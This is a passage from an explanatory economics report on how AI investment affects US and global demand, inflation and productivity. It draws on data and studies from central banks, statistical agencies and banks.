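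US spending on imports still adds to world demand. The $60 million for servers competes for factory space abroad, and some of the resulting price pressure can return to the US in import prices. Fiori and colleagues looked for this pattern in US data from 1993 to 2019. They used a statistical model to pick out technological advances that firms could exploit only by buying new equipment, identifying them by a lasting fall in the price of capital goods relative to consumer goods. After a typical advance, investment rose by about 2% within a year, and output gradually rose by about 0.5%. The current account deficit, the gap between what the country pays abroad and what it earns there, widened by about 0.2% of GDP. Import prices rose by about 1% in the first year. Computers were getting steadily cheaper during those decades and no longer are, so the effect on import prices could be larger this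 time.

### Do data centres displace other investment?

Even the net figures don't show how much smaller the economy would be without AI, because some of the electricians who wire data centres would otherwise have wired flats. Economists call this crowding out. Data centres compete with other projects for workers, materials and loans. If the central bank raises interest rates because demand is strong, that also discourages investment, especially in housing.

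Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the BIS, find little sign across countries that business investment has crowded out housing or public projects. They sorted economies by the AI preparedness index, an International Monetary Fund score of how ready a country was in 2023 to adopt and benefit from AI. Among 14 advanced economies, business investment has grown faster since late 2023 in those with high scores. They also compared total investment as a share of GDP in 32 economies up to the end of 2025. Total investment was higher in the better-prepared group, mainly because fewer of those countries had very low investment.

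In the United States, by contrast, total private investment had stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, the Minneapolis Fed found in August 2026. Investment in information processing equipment had risen sharply, but declines in the shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, business construction had offset the increase. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, said that a great opportunity to invest in AI ought to raise total investment, "but we have not done that in the aggregate".

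Knightley's figures also show that US business investment outside computers and software was lower than a year earlier in six consecutive quarters, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026. He says the technology boom has "effectively cannibalised" this investment.

The BIS economists compare countries by how prepared they were for AI, without measuring how much each spent on it. Well-prepared countries tend to be rich and stable, and may have had healthy investment anyway. The comparison of total investment uses levels, so it cannot show whether housing investment fell as data-centre investment rose. It also gives the United States no more weight than a small economy with few data centres. The Minneapolis Fed follows one heavily exposed country over time and can identify which kinds of investment shrank, but it has no comparison country to show what would have happened without AI.

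American housing also suffered because the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation kept mortgage rates high, and because house prices had risen beyond what many buyers could afford. Factory building fell partly because a wave of federally subsidised semiconductor plant construction had ended. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, wrote that data centres "squeezed out" home building in the third quarter, while Wiseman blamed mortgage rates for the same fall. Both may have contributed, but nobody has separated the two effects.

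Weak housing investment frees builders and materials whether or not AI is responsible, so the cause of the weakness matters less for current inflation than total demand does. It matters more for later inflation. The Minneapolis Fed article warns that if high mortgage rates are holding housing back, a cut in interest rates could revive it while data-centre spending is still rising, and total demand would jump.

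Falling housing investment may already be offsetting less of the growth in business investment. In the BEA's first estimate for the third quarter, housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%, while business investment, which is more than three times as large, rose at 12.7%. The fall in housing therefore cancelled only a small part of the increase. Higher interest rates would probably widen the gap between the two, because the companies building data centres hardly respond to rates. Paul Donovan, the chief economist of UBS Global Wealth Management, argued in November that the Federal Reserve could offset AI demand and high oil prices only by causing "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond to rates, Lichtenberg reported.

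### Terms of trade: who gains from dearer chips

Rising prices for chips and servers also move income between countries. If an economy's chip exports are worth 10% of its GDP and chip prices rise by 30% while nothing else changes, the same chips buy 30% more oil, food and machinery from abroad. Real GDP stays the same, but the country's purchasing power rises by about 3% of GDP. People can spend this extra income at home, which adds to demand.

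Korea, which makes most of the world's memory chips, is the clearest real case. Its terms of trade have improved even though it buys most of its oil from the Persian Gulf. How much the gain adds to Korean demand depends on who receives it. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, five firms earned 43% of Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. Their windfall reaches households only through wages, bonuses, dividends and taxes. The firms may save much of it or spend it on imported equipment, so domestic demand probably rises by less than national income. The BIS economists also see a risk that large export windfalls feed asset-price bubbles.

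Fiori and colleagues measured how strongly past American investment booms affected other countries. Output in Korea and Taiwan (which BIS papers call Chinese Taipei) responded more than their overall trade with the United States would suggest, and Mexico's response was about as large. Canada trades heavily with the United States, but its output responded only modestly. Inflation abroad rose little, except in economies with very concentrated technology exports, such as Taiwan.

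Countries that import AI equipment lose from the same price rises, and the United States is the largest of them. Knightley puts its imports of technology goods at $60 billion a month and its exports at $17 billion. If the prices of all these goods rose by 10%, Americans would pay $6 billion more a month and earn $1.7 billion more, a net loss of $4.3 billion a month, or about 0.16% of GDP over a year.

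This loss would fall first on a few rich technology companies, not directly on American consumers. The companies can pay the higher bill from profits or by borrowing. If they buy the same number of servers at the higher price, the country sends more money abroad without cutting its spending at home. Demand falls only if they respond by building less or by charging their customers more. Many American households have also gained from AI as shareholders.

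### What shareholders spend

AI companies made up 24% of US stock-market value in 2022 and 40% in 2025, according to the Bulletin. Knightley calculates that the S&P 500 share index has risen 90% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that American households' financial assets have grown from $109 trillion to $142 trillion.

Economists usually estimate the wealth effect with one multiplication:

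extra spending per year = increase in wealth × share of each extra dollar that households spend

The second number is small and disputed. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) puts it at four cents for each dollar of share wealth. Knightley cites a 2025 Federal Reserve paper that found large differences by income. The top fifth of households spend 0.8 cents of an extra dollar, and everyone else 7.5 cents. The top fifth hold 72% of American wealth, so if gains were spread in proportion, the average would be:

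0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 7.5 = 2.7 cents

The Federal Reserve paper itself gives 2.6 cents. Knightley assumes only 1.5 cents, because wealth has become more concentrated since the paper's data ended. With the same two spending rates, 1.5 cents would be about right if the top fifth received 90% of the gains.

At 1.5 cents per dollar, the $33 trillion increase in wealth would raise spending by about $500 billion. Knightley spreads this sum over the whole period since 2022 and gets $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. But economists normally use such an estimate to mean that households spend the extra 1.5 cents every year for as long as the wealth lasts. On that reading, spending would now be about $500 billion a year higher, or 1.5% of GDP. The $33 trillion includes ordinary saving and gains on assets unrelated to AI, so only part of the effect is due to AI.

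Other estimates differ in which assets they include:

- Gains in 30 AI-linked shares supported about $180 billion of consumer spending a year, according to a JPMorgan estimate that Axios (2025) reported. This is a little under 1% of consumer spending.
- The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that household holdings of the seven largest technology shares grew by $3.8 trillion in 2025. It calculated that this added 0.4 percentage points to consumption growth and 0.3 to GDP growth in the fourth quarter, as Fortune (2026) reported.
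- Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a Banque de France study, considered household wealth of all kinds. They attributed about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising wealth.
- INSEE (2026), the French statistical office, found a much smaller effect, 0.1 percentage points of US growth in 2025.

A percentage point of consumption growth adds about two-thirds of a point to GDP growth, so the estimates for 2025 range from 0.1 to almost 0.7 points. All of them depend on how households reacted to past gains. The study by Bigot and Espic, for instance, uses spending rates by income group that Beach, Gamber and Moran estimated at the Federal Reserve, according to Econbrowser's *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?*. The effect of share prices on spending is also hard to isolate, because good economic news raises both.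 The middle of the range seems more plausible than either end, which would make the wealth effect about as important for US demand as data centres are after subtracting imports.

Share prices have to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Econbrowser's August post estimated that consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower if households' inflation-adjusted wealth were flat in 2026. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to cause this. Oxford Economics finds that losses reduce spending by more than gains of the same size increase it. Brown reported that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October and that households saved 4.1% of their income, up from 3.6% in September. Share prices may not be the reason, and one month is weak evidence of a change in trend.

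### Borrowed money and a possible bust

According to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI companies raised $79 billion from bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025, and their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies doubled from about 4% to 8%. Private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI-related firms grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion by 2025, about 8% of the funds' total lending.

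Borrowing lets the companies spend more than they earn, which increases demand now. It also makes the boom depend on lenders' confidence. A company that builds from its own profits can continue through a bad year if its managers still believe in the project, but one that relies on new loans may have to stop building if lenders stop lending.

The BIS annual report describes how competition could lead companies to overinvest in AI. Many companies seem to believe that a few winners will take most of the market, so each has a reason to outspend its rivals. In a model of such a contest, investment keeps rising while the sector's combined surplus (revenue minus investment and debt costs) shrinks. The surplus can turn negative if AI proves only half as productive as expected and some of the financing unwinds. Shortages of power and chips may make the overinvestment worse, because companies sign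 long contracts to secure future supplies. The report compares the AI boom with those in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and dotcom companies. Each of these breakthroughs attracted more capital than its returns could justify, and each boom ended in a fall in investment and a recession.

The way AI companies finance each other could speed up the fall. Chip makers and data-centre owners buy stakes in AI developers, which promise to buy chips or computing power from them. Part of the revenue that seems to justify the investment therefore comes from the investors' own money. Other firms borrow to build data centres and lease them to large technology companies on long contracts with exit clauses. If the tenants leave, the owners still have to repay their loans.

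After a bust, AI would push inflation down instead of up. Companies would first cancel data centres, so builders and equipment suppliers would lose orders. Many construction contractors have weak balance sheets, so some would fail. Lenders would then charge more or lend less, including to small firms that now rely on private credit but have no connection to AI. Households would also cut their spending as share prices fell.

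The loss of share wealth alone could noticeably reduce demand. Suppose American households lost $10 trillion. At Oxford Economics' figure of four cents per dollar lost, they would cut spending by $400 billion a year, or 1.2% of GDP. At Knightley's figure of 1.5 cents, they would cut it by $150 billion, or just under 0.5% of GDP. With the Phillips-curve slope of 0.2 from the earlier worked example, these cuts would lower inflation by 0.24 or 0.09 percentage points over a year. The fall in investment and tighter credit would lower it further, and could easily have a larger effect.

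If American companies stopped buying servers, imports would limit the effect on the US economy, because much of the lost demand would be for goods made in other countries, which now receive much of the extra demand. Korea and Taiwan would sell fewer chips at lower prices, so they would lose both output and the purchasing power they had gained. Losses from falling share prices would affect more countries, because US companies make up about 64% of a leading index of global shares and investors in many countries own them.

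## What price data show about AI and inflation

If AI is adding to demand, it should already have raised some prices, most likely those of chips, electronics, software and electricity. Several of these prices rose sharply in 2026. But American households spend little on most of these things, so the increases have added only slightly to consumer inflation.

### Relative prices and general inflation

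When laptops go up by 10% and no other price changes, laptops have become dearer relative to rent, food and haircuts. Average prices rise too, because laptops are part of the average, but only a little:

contribution to inflation = weight × price change

An item's weight is its share of household spending. At a weight of 0.3%, a 10% price rise adds 0.03 percentage points to inflation. If laptops stay at the new price, they stop adding to the annual inflation rate after twelve months. Other prices may also rise more slowly or fall, because households that pay more for laptops have less left to spend in restaurants.

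General inflation means that most prices keep rising together. This requires total spending to grow faster than the volume of goods and services year after year, which a shortage of one product cannot cause by itself. But a shortage can start the process. Carmakers that pay more for chips may charge more for cars. Workers whose bills go up may ask for higher pay, and employers who agree may raise their prices. If the central bank lets total spending grow enough to cover these increases, no other prices have to fall.

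Early in the Iran war, the bond investor PIMCO thought the price increases were unlikely to spread through wages. PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories* noted that the US labour market was less tight than in 2021–22, and that households were not receiving large government payments like those after the pandemic. But it warned that higher expected inflation could still push up wages.

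By autumn the increases looked broader. US consumer prices rose by 0.4% in October, and core prices, which exclude food and energy, rose by 0.3%. Both increases were 0.1 percentage points above forecasts, according to *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026). Riccardo Trezzi, a former Federal Reserve economist, told Rugaber that inflation was "broad, persistent, a little bit everywhere". Economists can test whether inflation is broad by counting how many prices are rising quickly, but a broad rise would not show that AI had caused it.

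AI can also raise prices that have no visible connection with it. If data-centre electricians and owners of technology shares eat out more often, restaurants may raise their prices, and nobody records the increase as an effect of AI. With the slope of 0.2 from the earlier example, a 1% output gap caused by AI would add 0.2 percentage points to inflation, spread across hundreds of prices. The prices of AI-related goods are therefore good evidence of shortages, but much of AI's effect on total demand doesn't show up in them.

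### Chips, computers and phones

The shortages appear first in trade between companies. Waugh (2026) found that US imports of AI-related products grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while all other imports grew by 3% (*Trade in AI-Related Products*, National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35053). Waugh used a large language model to analyse data on more than 18,000 products, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*.

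Import values combine prices with quantities, and Waugh's paper does not separate the two. If prices had risen by 20%, for instance, a 73% increase in value would mean only 44% more goods. Aldasoro and colleagues provide direct evidence on prices in the July Bulletin. Drawing on Waugh's work, they compared the prices of American exports with high AI content to those of other exports. Prices of the high-AI exports rose markedly over two years, while those of the others fell or stayed broadly flat. However, the buyers are foreign and many are companies, so the comparison does not establish what American households pay.

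Computers have stopped getting cheaper in the United States. The official price index for computers sold to American buyers fell in 2023 and 2024 and then rose by 0.2% in 2025, according to BEA's *Gross domestic purchases* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which also compiles the consumer price index (CPI), publishes a narrow index of what manufacturers charge for certain computer equipment. That index stayed the same from October to January and then jumped by 7.5% in February 2026, according to *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026).

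Households rarely buy chips separately, so the CPI has no separate weight for them. They mostly buy chips inside other products, whose prices rise by a smaller percentage than chip prices do. If memory makes up a tenth of the cost of making a laptop and the price of memory doubles, the laptop costs 10% more to make. If computer makers then raise their prices by the same 10%, and computers have a weight of 0.3% in the CPI, consumer inflation rises by 0.03 percentage points.

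By spring, soaring memory prices were raising costs for makers of laptops, smartphones and cars, but consumers were so far paying only part of the increase, according to David Kelly, chief global strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman: AI will save the economy someday*, also reports a forecast by Goldman Sachs analysts that average selling prices of computers and non-Apple smartphones would rise by about 10% in 2026.

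The table shows the price changes that have reached the CPI. The October figures come from BLS's *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). A government shutdown stopped price collection in October 2025, so for most items BLS cannot publish a twelve-month change to October 2026. The annual figures therefore end in July, or in August for electricity. The contributions calculated from them are approximate because the weights shift as prices change.

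| | Weight in the CPI | Price change in October | Contribution in October | Latest 12-month change | Contribution over those 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 0.322% | +0.5% | +0.002 points | +3.9% | +0.01 points |
| Software and accessories | 0.030% | −1.5% | 0.000 points | +21.2% | +0.01 points |
| Phones and related devices | 0.400% | +0.5% | +0.002 points | −11.8% | −0.05 points |
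| Electricity | 2.513% | +0.9% | +0.023 points | +3.8% | +0.1 points |

Computer prices fell by 4% between September and December 2025, perhaps partly because of holiday discounts, then rose by 3.1% in January 2026, according to BLS's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). The index's computer category also includes tablets, printers, monitors and hard drives, so higher storage prices affect it directly as well as through the price of finished computers.

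The increases then sped up. Computer prices rose about 5.7% in the three months to October, an annual rate of 25%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). A separate index for wage earners' households rose 8.5% between June and September, according to BLS's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers* (2026). Analysts at TD Securities and Morgan Stanley pointed to AI companies' demand for chips. Yet a 25% rise in computer prices over a whole year would add only 0.08 percentage points to inflation.

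Falling phone prices have more than offset this. BLS found that information technology goods as a whole became 4.8% cheaper in the year to July, lowering inflation by about 0.04 points. This is hard to reconcile with a claim Lichtenberg quotes from Thomas Carroll of the investment bank Stifel, that technology goods are rising in price faster than wages for the first time in 65 years. Carroll may have used another index or a narrower group of goods. The fall in phone prices may be ending, because smartphone prices rose by 1.4% in October, their largest monthly increase on record. But Apple launched a new model, the iPhone Duo, that month, so the rise may not indicate a trend.

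### Electricity

Electricity matters far more to the CPI, because households spend about eight times as much on it as on computers. Its contribution in October works out as follows:

1. Electricity had a weight of 2.513%, so households spent about $2.51 of every $100 on it.
2. Its price rose by 0.9% after seasonal adjustment.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.02513 × 0.9 = 0.023 percentage points.

Consumer prices overall rose 0.4% that month, so electricity accounted for roughly a seventeenth of the increase. Restaurant meals and other food away from home contributed slightly more.

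The October rise in electricity prices was the largest in six months, but prices had been almost flat since April. The monthly changes in BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026), the October release, add up to an increase of only 0.6% in half a year. Household bills fell by 0.7% in October before seasonal adjustment. Electricity prices had risen faster earlier, by 4.8% in the twelve months to February, twice the overall inflation rate (BLS, 2026).

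Data centres are a plausible cause. American electricity production barely changed for more than a decade, then grew by 2.5% in 2024, 2.4% in 2025 and 3% in the year to March 2026, by Kelly's figures. When demand rises faster than companies can build power plants and lines, prices go up. But fuel costs rose too. Many American power plants burn gas, and gas prices must have risen even faster than electricity prices, because the price of electricity and piped gas combined was up by 6.3% in the year to February.

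Two 2025 forecasts that Lane cited in his July speech allow a rough comparison. In one, International Monetary Fund economists simulated scenarios in which AI raised US electricity prices by as much as 8.6% by 2030. That is about 1.7% a year over five years, on top of any other changes in electricity prices. At electricity's current weight in the price index, it would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to inflation.

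Electricity prices rose by 3.8% in the year to August 2026, 1.4 percentage points more than core inflation, according to the August release of BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026). That is close to the pace in the IMF economists' scenario, so electricity prices have not run far ahead of the forecast. But it doesn't confirm the scenario, because the economists were estimating AI's effect alone and the actual increase had several causes.

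In the other forecast, European Central Bank economists considered an extreme case in which gas alone met all the extra electricity demand from data centres. Gas prices would then rise by around 9% in Europe and Asia and 7% in the United States by 2026, with AI data centres accounting for about 2 points of the increase. American households paid 4.4% more for piped gas in the year to August, but their bills also cover pipes and service, while the forecast covered only the gas itself. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz then disrupted the world gas market, making an AI effect of 2 points too small to detect.

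### Software and quality adjustment

Software companies have raised prices sharply while adding AI features. Microsoft raised the price of a personal Microsoft 365 subscription by 30% in January 2025, the product's first price increase. Adobe raised the price of a photography package by 50% soon afterwards, and Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45% in August 2025. Lichtenberg writes that companies used the AI features as "cover" for these increases, but the features also cost money to run.

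Statisticians want to compare the same product over time, so they try to remove the part of a price change that reflects a change in quality. If a laptop goes from $1,000 to $1,050 but is 10% better, its quality-adjusted price is $1,050 ÷ 1.10, or about $955. The buyer pays 5% more, but the index falls by about 4.5%. Such adjustments probably explain much of the recorded fall in phone prices. They can also raise the recorded price. If expensive memory led a manufacturer to sell the same phone with less storage at the same price, a full adjustment would show an increase.

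Statisticians have made no such adjustment for the AI features in software, according to Goldman Sachs. Suppose a subscription rises from $10 to $13 a month, which the index records as a 30% increase. If the average subscriber values the new features at $2, the like-for-like increase is only 10%, and measured inflation is too high. If subscribers never wanted the features and cannot buy the old version, 30% is about right. Nobody knows the average value, so the size of the error is uncertain. Statisticians also divide spending by prices to estimate how much people bought, so overstating the price increase leads them to understate software output.

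The size of this problem depends on the index. The Federal Reserve prefers the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index to the CPI. The PCE index covers more kinds of spending, including medical care that employers and the government pay for. Housing makes up about 34% of the CPI but 16% of the PCE index, while information and communication products have more weight in the PCE index, according to PIMCO. A 21.2% rise in software prices adds less than 0.01 percentage points to CPI inflation. If software made up a hypothetical 1% of the PCE index, the same rise would add 0.2 percentage points to PCE inflation.

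PCE inflation is usually 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points below CPI inflation, but by February 2026 it was 0.6 points above it, one of the largest reversals since 1985. PIMCO attributes a meaningful part of the change to technology prices. It also names tariffs and annual price increases for streaming and mobile phone services, so AI cannot explain the whole gap.

### Goldman Sachs' estimate

The best-known estimate of AI's total effect on consumer prices comes from *AI and (measured) inflation: up then down*, a May 2026 note by Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis. He estimated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation and 0.1 points to core CPI inflation over the previous year, and forecast that it would add the same amounts over the following year.

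Abecasis traced AI's effect through electronics, software and electricity. Core inflation excludes energy, so neither the 0.3 nor the 0.1 includes electricity bills. Goldman Sachs separately expected electricity to add 0.1 to 0.2 points to overall PCE inflation over the next couple of years.

Even the 0.1-point estimate for core CPI is larger than the CPI table would suggest, since computers and software together added only about 0.02 points and phones subtracted more than that. The twelve-month periods differ, but the gap is probably also there because AI's effect on a price is measured against what the price would have been without AI. For example, if phones became 12% cheaper but would have become 15% cheaper with normal memory prices, AI added about 0.01 points to inflation even though phone prices fell. Such estimates depend on an economist's judgement of how each price would otherwise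 have moved, and a different judgement could easily halve or double a number this small.

Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, wrote the note for clients who trade on views about inflation and interest rates. The July Bulletin cites only this note for its statement that near-term inflationary effects may be emerging, "albeit modestly". The BIS economists made no estimate of their own, so their statement adds little independent support.

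Goldman Sachs itself has since played down the PCE figure. In its *US midyear outlook*, the bank referred to "mismeasured, exaggerated effects of AI demand in the PCE index" and expected them to weaken. The word "measured" in the title of Abecasis's note also distinguishes the index from the prices people pay. The index can rise by 0.3 points while the price of the same product rises by less. This objection applies less to the CPI effect, because software has so little weight in the CPI, but that effect was small from the start.

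### Tariffs and the energy shock

Tariffs raised the prices of many goods at the same time as AI did. This makes it harder to isolate AI's effect on prices, but less so for AI-related goods, because the US government exempted many of them from tariffs. Waugh found that 69% of AI-related imports by value were on at least one exemption list. By the end of 2025, AI-related imports faced an effective tariff rate of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other imports, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). If tariffs were the main cause of the price increases, other goods should have risen in price more than AI-related goods.

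The largest tariff increases came in April 2025, and by mid-2026 Goldman Sachs thought they were adding a negligible amount to inflation each month, so the rise in computer prices from July to October 2026 probably has another cause. But companies passed on tariffs at different speeds, and a delayed increase can look like strong demand. PIMCO found that tariffs had little effect on clothing prices until early 2026, when jewellery and women's clothing became noticeably more expensive.

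The energy shock is much larger than any estimate of AI's direct effect on inflation. Petrol cost 37.4% more in October 2026 than a year earlier. It made up about 3% of the price index before the increase, so it added a little over one percentage point to annual inflation. The Star-Telegram reported that PCE inflation rose from 2.9% in February to 4.1% in May. That 1.2-point rise in three months is four times what Abecasis attributed to AI over a year.

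Core inflation excludes food and energy, but energy prices still affect it because it includes goods and services that take fuel to produce. Air fares, for example, rose by 25.5% in the year to July, probably in large part because of jet fuel prices. With a weight of about 1%, they added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to consumer inflation, more than twice what Abecasis estimated for AI in the core CPI. An economist who looked for AI's effect on core inflation without removing air fares could mistake the effect of expensive fuel for strong demand.

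The war also affects chips. Chip factories use a lot of energy and need helium, for which they have no substitute. PIMCO reported that the war had doubled the spot price of helium and that some large Asian chipmakers had only about six months of stocks. The war may therefore have caused part of the later increase in computer prices. Lost supply also raises prices more when AI companies are already buying everything that factories can make.

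The best evidence that AI had its own effect on inflation comes from before the war began on 28 February. In the year to February, petrol prices fell 5.6% and overall energy prices rose only 0.5%, but electricity prices rose 4.8%. PIMCO found that prices of memory products, gaming hardware and software were also rising sharply by then. Three-month annualised core PCE inflation had risen from 2.4% in November to 4.1% in February. Oil prices cannot explain these increases, though tariffs and natural gas prices can explain some of them.

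### Has AI lowered any prices?

Evidence of falling prices is much weaker. The Minneapolis Fed concluded in August that disinflation from AI was possible but "not yet evident". The clearest price drop is in AI itself, where developers now pay far less for a model of given ability than they did a few years ago. But businesses are the main buyers, so this hardly affects the CPI directly.

If AI were already making services cheaper, the effect should appear early in the price of office work that software can partly do. The CPI is only a crude test of this. Fees for tax returns and other accounting rose by 4.1% in the year to July, faster than the 3.4% rise in all consumer prices. Prices for photographers and photo processing rose by only 0.9%, but this category is tiny and its prices could be weak for many reasons. BLS published no figure for legal services. Car insurance prices fell by 4.5%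 and mobile phone service prices by 3.6%, but these prices change for reasons such as accident costs and competition, and there is no evidence that AI caused either fall.

AI may have lowered firms' costs without yet lowering consumer prices. An accountancy firm that uses AI to finish a tax return in half the time can keep its fee and earn more until a competitor undercuts it. The AI supplier may also take part of the saving. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton model firms that buy AI from abroad and show how the supplier's market power affects what those firms' customers pay. If AI saves a firm $10 on each job but the supplier charges $8 for it, the firm can cut its price by only $2 without earning less per job. With more competition among suppliers, customers could receive most of the $10.

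Investors seem to expect this competition in software. Shares in subscription software companies fell in February 2026, which the BIS economists give as an example of AI disrupting an industry's business model. If customers can use AI to build their own tools, or new companies can write rival programs cheaply, software prices should eventually fall. Consumer software prices were still 21.2% higher in July than a year earlier, though the index fell by 1.5% in October. Kelly expects AI to hold down other prices too, partly by making it easier for buyers to compare them.

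## What experiments and productivity statistics show about supply

In experiments, AI has made people much faster at some tasks, and US output per hour is growing faster than it did in the decade before the pandemic. But most of that pickup in growth began before companies widely used generative AI, and much of the recent growth seems to come from extra equipment and busier workplaces.

### Experiments on single tasks

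The most reliable evidence comes from experiments that give AI to some workers and not to others, preferably at random. If workers chose for themselves, the most able might adopt AI first, and their higher productivity would look like an effect of AI.

Early studies found that AI made workers much more productive. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks took 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to Lane, who cited both studies in his July speech.

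Cui and colleagues (2025) combined the results of three field experiments on almost 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who were randomly given a coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in 2025. It had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time they save.

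METR's experiment had only sixteen participants, who used tools from early 2025. When METR repeated it with newer tools, the results pointed towards faster work, but the comparison was unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Newer models are also much more capable. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper from November, that the models can complete longer and longer software tasks. The published trials therefore probably understate what AI could do for a programmer at the end of 2026.

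The studies' results may also differ because the workers had different levels of experience. Aldasoro and colleagues note that less experienced workers often gain more from AI than senior ones. A new support agent can learn from suggestions based on what the best agents say, while a programmer who already knows a project has less to learn and still has to check the AI's work.

Company executives report much smaller effects than most of the experiments show. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, who said AI had made little difference to productivity over the previous three years. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, cited the survey in her February speech *The AI Moment?* (2026). Both findings can be right, because a large gain on one task may add little to a firm's overall productivity.

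### From one task to the whole economy

A simple multiplication gives a first estimate of the total effect:

working time saved = time saved per task × share of tasks affected × share of firms adopting

Suppose AI cuts the time for a task by 30%, such tasks take up 20% of working time, and firms with 40% of all workers adopt it. The numbers are invented:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.024, or 2.4%

Workers who use AI finish the affected tasks in 30% less time. If they use the saved time to produce more of the same things, overall output per hour rises by about 2.5%. If firms adopt AI gradually over ten years, this gain adds only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

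The estimate depends on what counts as adoption. In a European Central Bank survey of 5,000 euro area firms, two-thirds said their employees use AI, but only 7% of firms use it significantly. The formula gives a saving of 4% of working time with an adoption rate of two-thirds, and 0.4% with a rate of 7%. The larger figure is too high if most of those employees use AI only occasionally, and the smaller one leaves out any time that occasional users save.

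Workers are taking up AI quickly. The share of euro area employees who use it rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, according to Lane, whereas the internet and personal computers took about a decade to reach similar levels. Use is higher among university-educated people (47%) than among others (28%). Firms that use little or no AI blame a lack of skills, ethical concerns and incompatible computer systems. Adoption is also growing rapidly in the United States, but Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

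Saving time on a task also doesn't guarantee more output. Daly gave the example of lenders that use AI to review documents at the start of a loan application and to check the application at the end, but leave the rest of the process unchanged. Suppose staff spend ten hours on each loan, including two on documents, and AI halves the document time. The bank saves 10% of the staff time per loan, but customers may not notice any difference if it still has to wait three weeks for a property valuation.

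The bank produces more only if it finds more borrowers for its staff to serve. If it cuts jobs instead, the economy gains when those workers produce something elsewhere, but gains less if their new jobs are less productive. The bank also has to pay for the AI, which uses chips and electricity that the economy could have used for something else.

The multiplication can also underestimate the productivity gain, because it assumes that people keep producing the same things. AI may lead to new products or speed up research, and productivity could then keep growing after every firm has adopted it.

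### Estimates for the whole economy

The July Bulletin's median estimate is that AI adds 0.48 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of overall efficiency. Aldasoro and colleagues took it from six studies, four of them about the United States, one about the euro area and one about the G7 countries. At that rate, AI would make the economy about 5% more productive after ten years.

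Such studies generally start from the gains in task experiments and scale them up, as *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) explains. The median is therefore a summary of forecasts, not a measure of AI's effect on the economy so far. It also depends on the experiments and is affected by their weaknesses.

The lowest of the six estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He used a result known as Hulten's theorem. For small changes, it says that the gain in TFP equals the cost saving on the affected tasks multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP. He assumed that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and reduce their cost by about 14.4%:

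0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07% a year. Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, think AI could affect a much larger share of the economy. They estimate the share at about 10% of US GDP in the short run and 15% over two decades, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). With Acemoglu's cost saving, a 10% share would give a gain of 1.4%, about twice his result.

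Lane collected estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth. The table shows those from Acemoglu, Antonin Bergeaud, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, ECB staff, the OECD, Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey.

| Estimate | What it measures | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2025) | TFP | less than 0.07 |
| ECB staff, slow adoption | TFP | about 0.2 |
| Bergeaud (2024) | TFP | 0.29 |
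| ECB staff, fast adoption | TFP | 0.3–0.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | TFP | 0.68 |
| OECD (2025), highly exposed countries | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Labour productivity | about 1.5 |
| McKinsey (2023), including other automation | Labour productivity | up to 3.4 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. When TFP rises, firms usually buy more equipment, which raises output per hour further. If capital earns a third of national income, a lasting 0.5-point gain in TFP growth eventually raises labour productivity growth by about 0.75 points. McKinsey's figure is higher still because it includes other kinds of automation.

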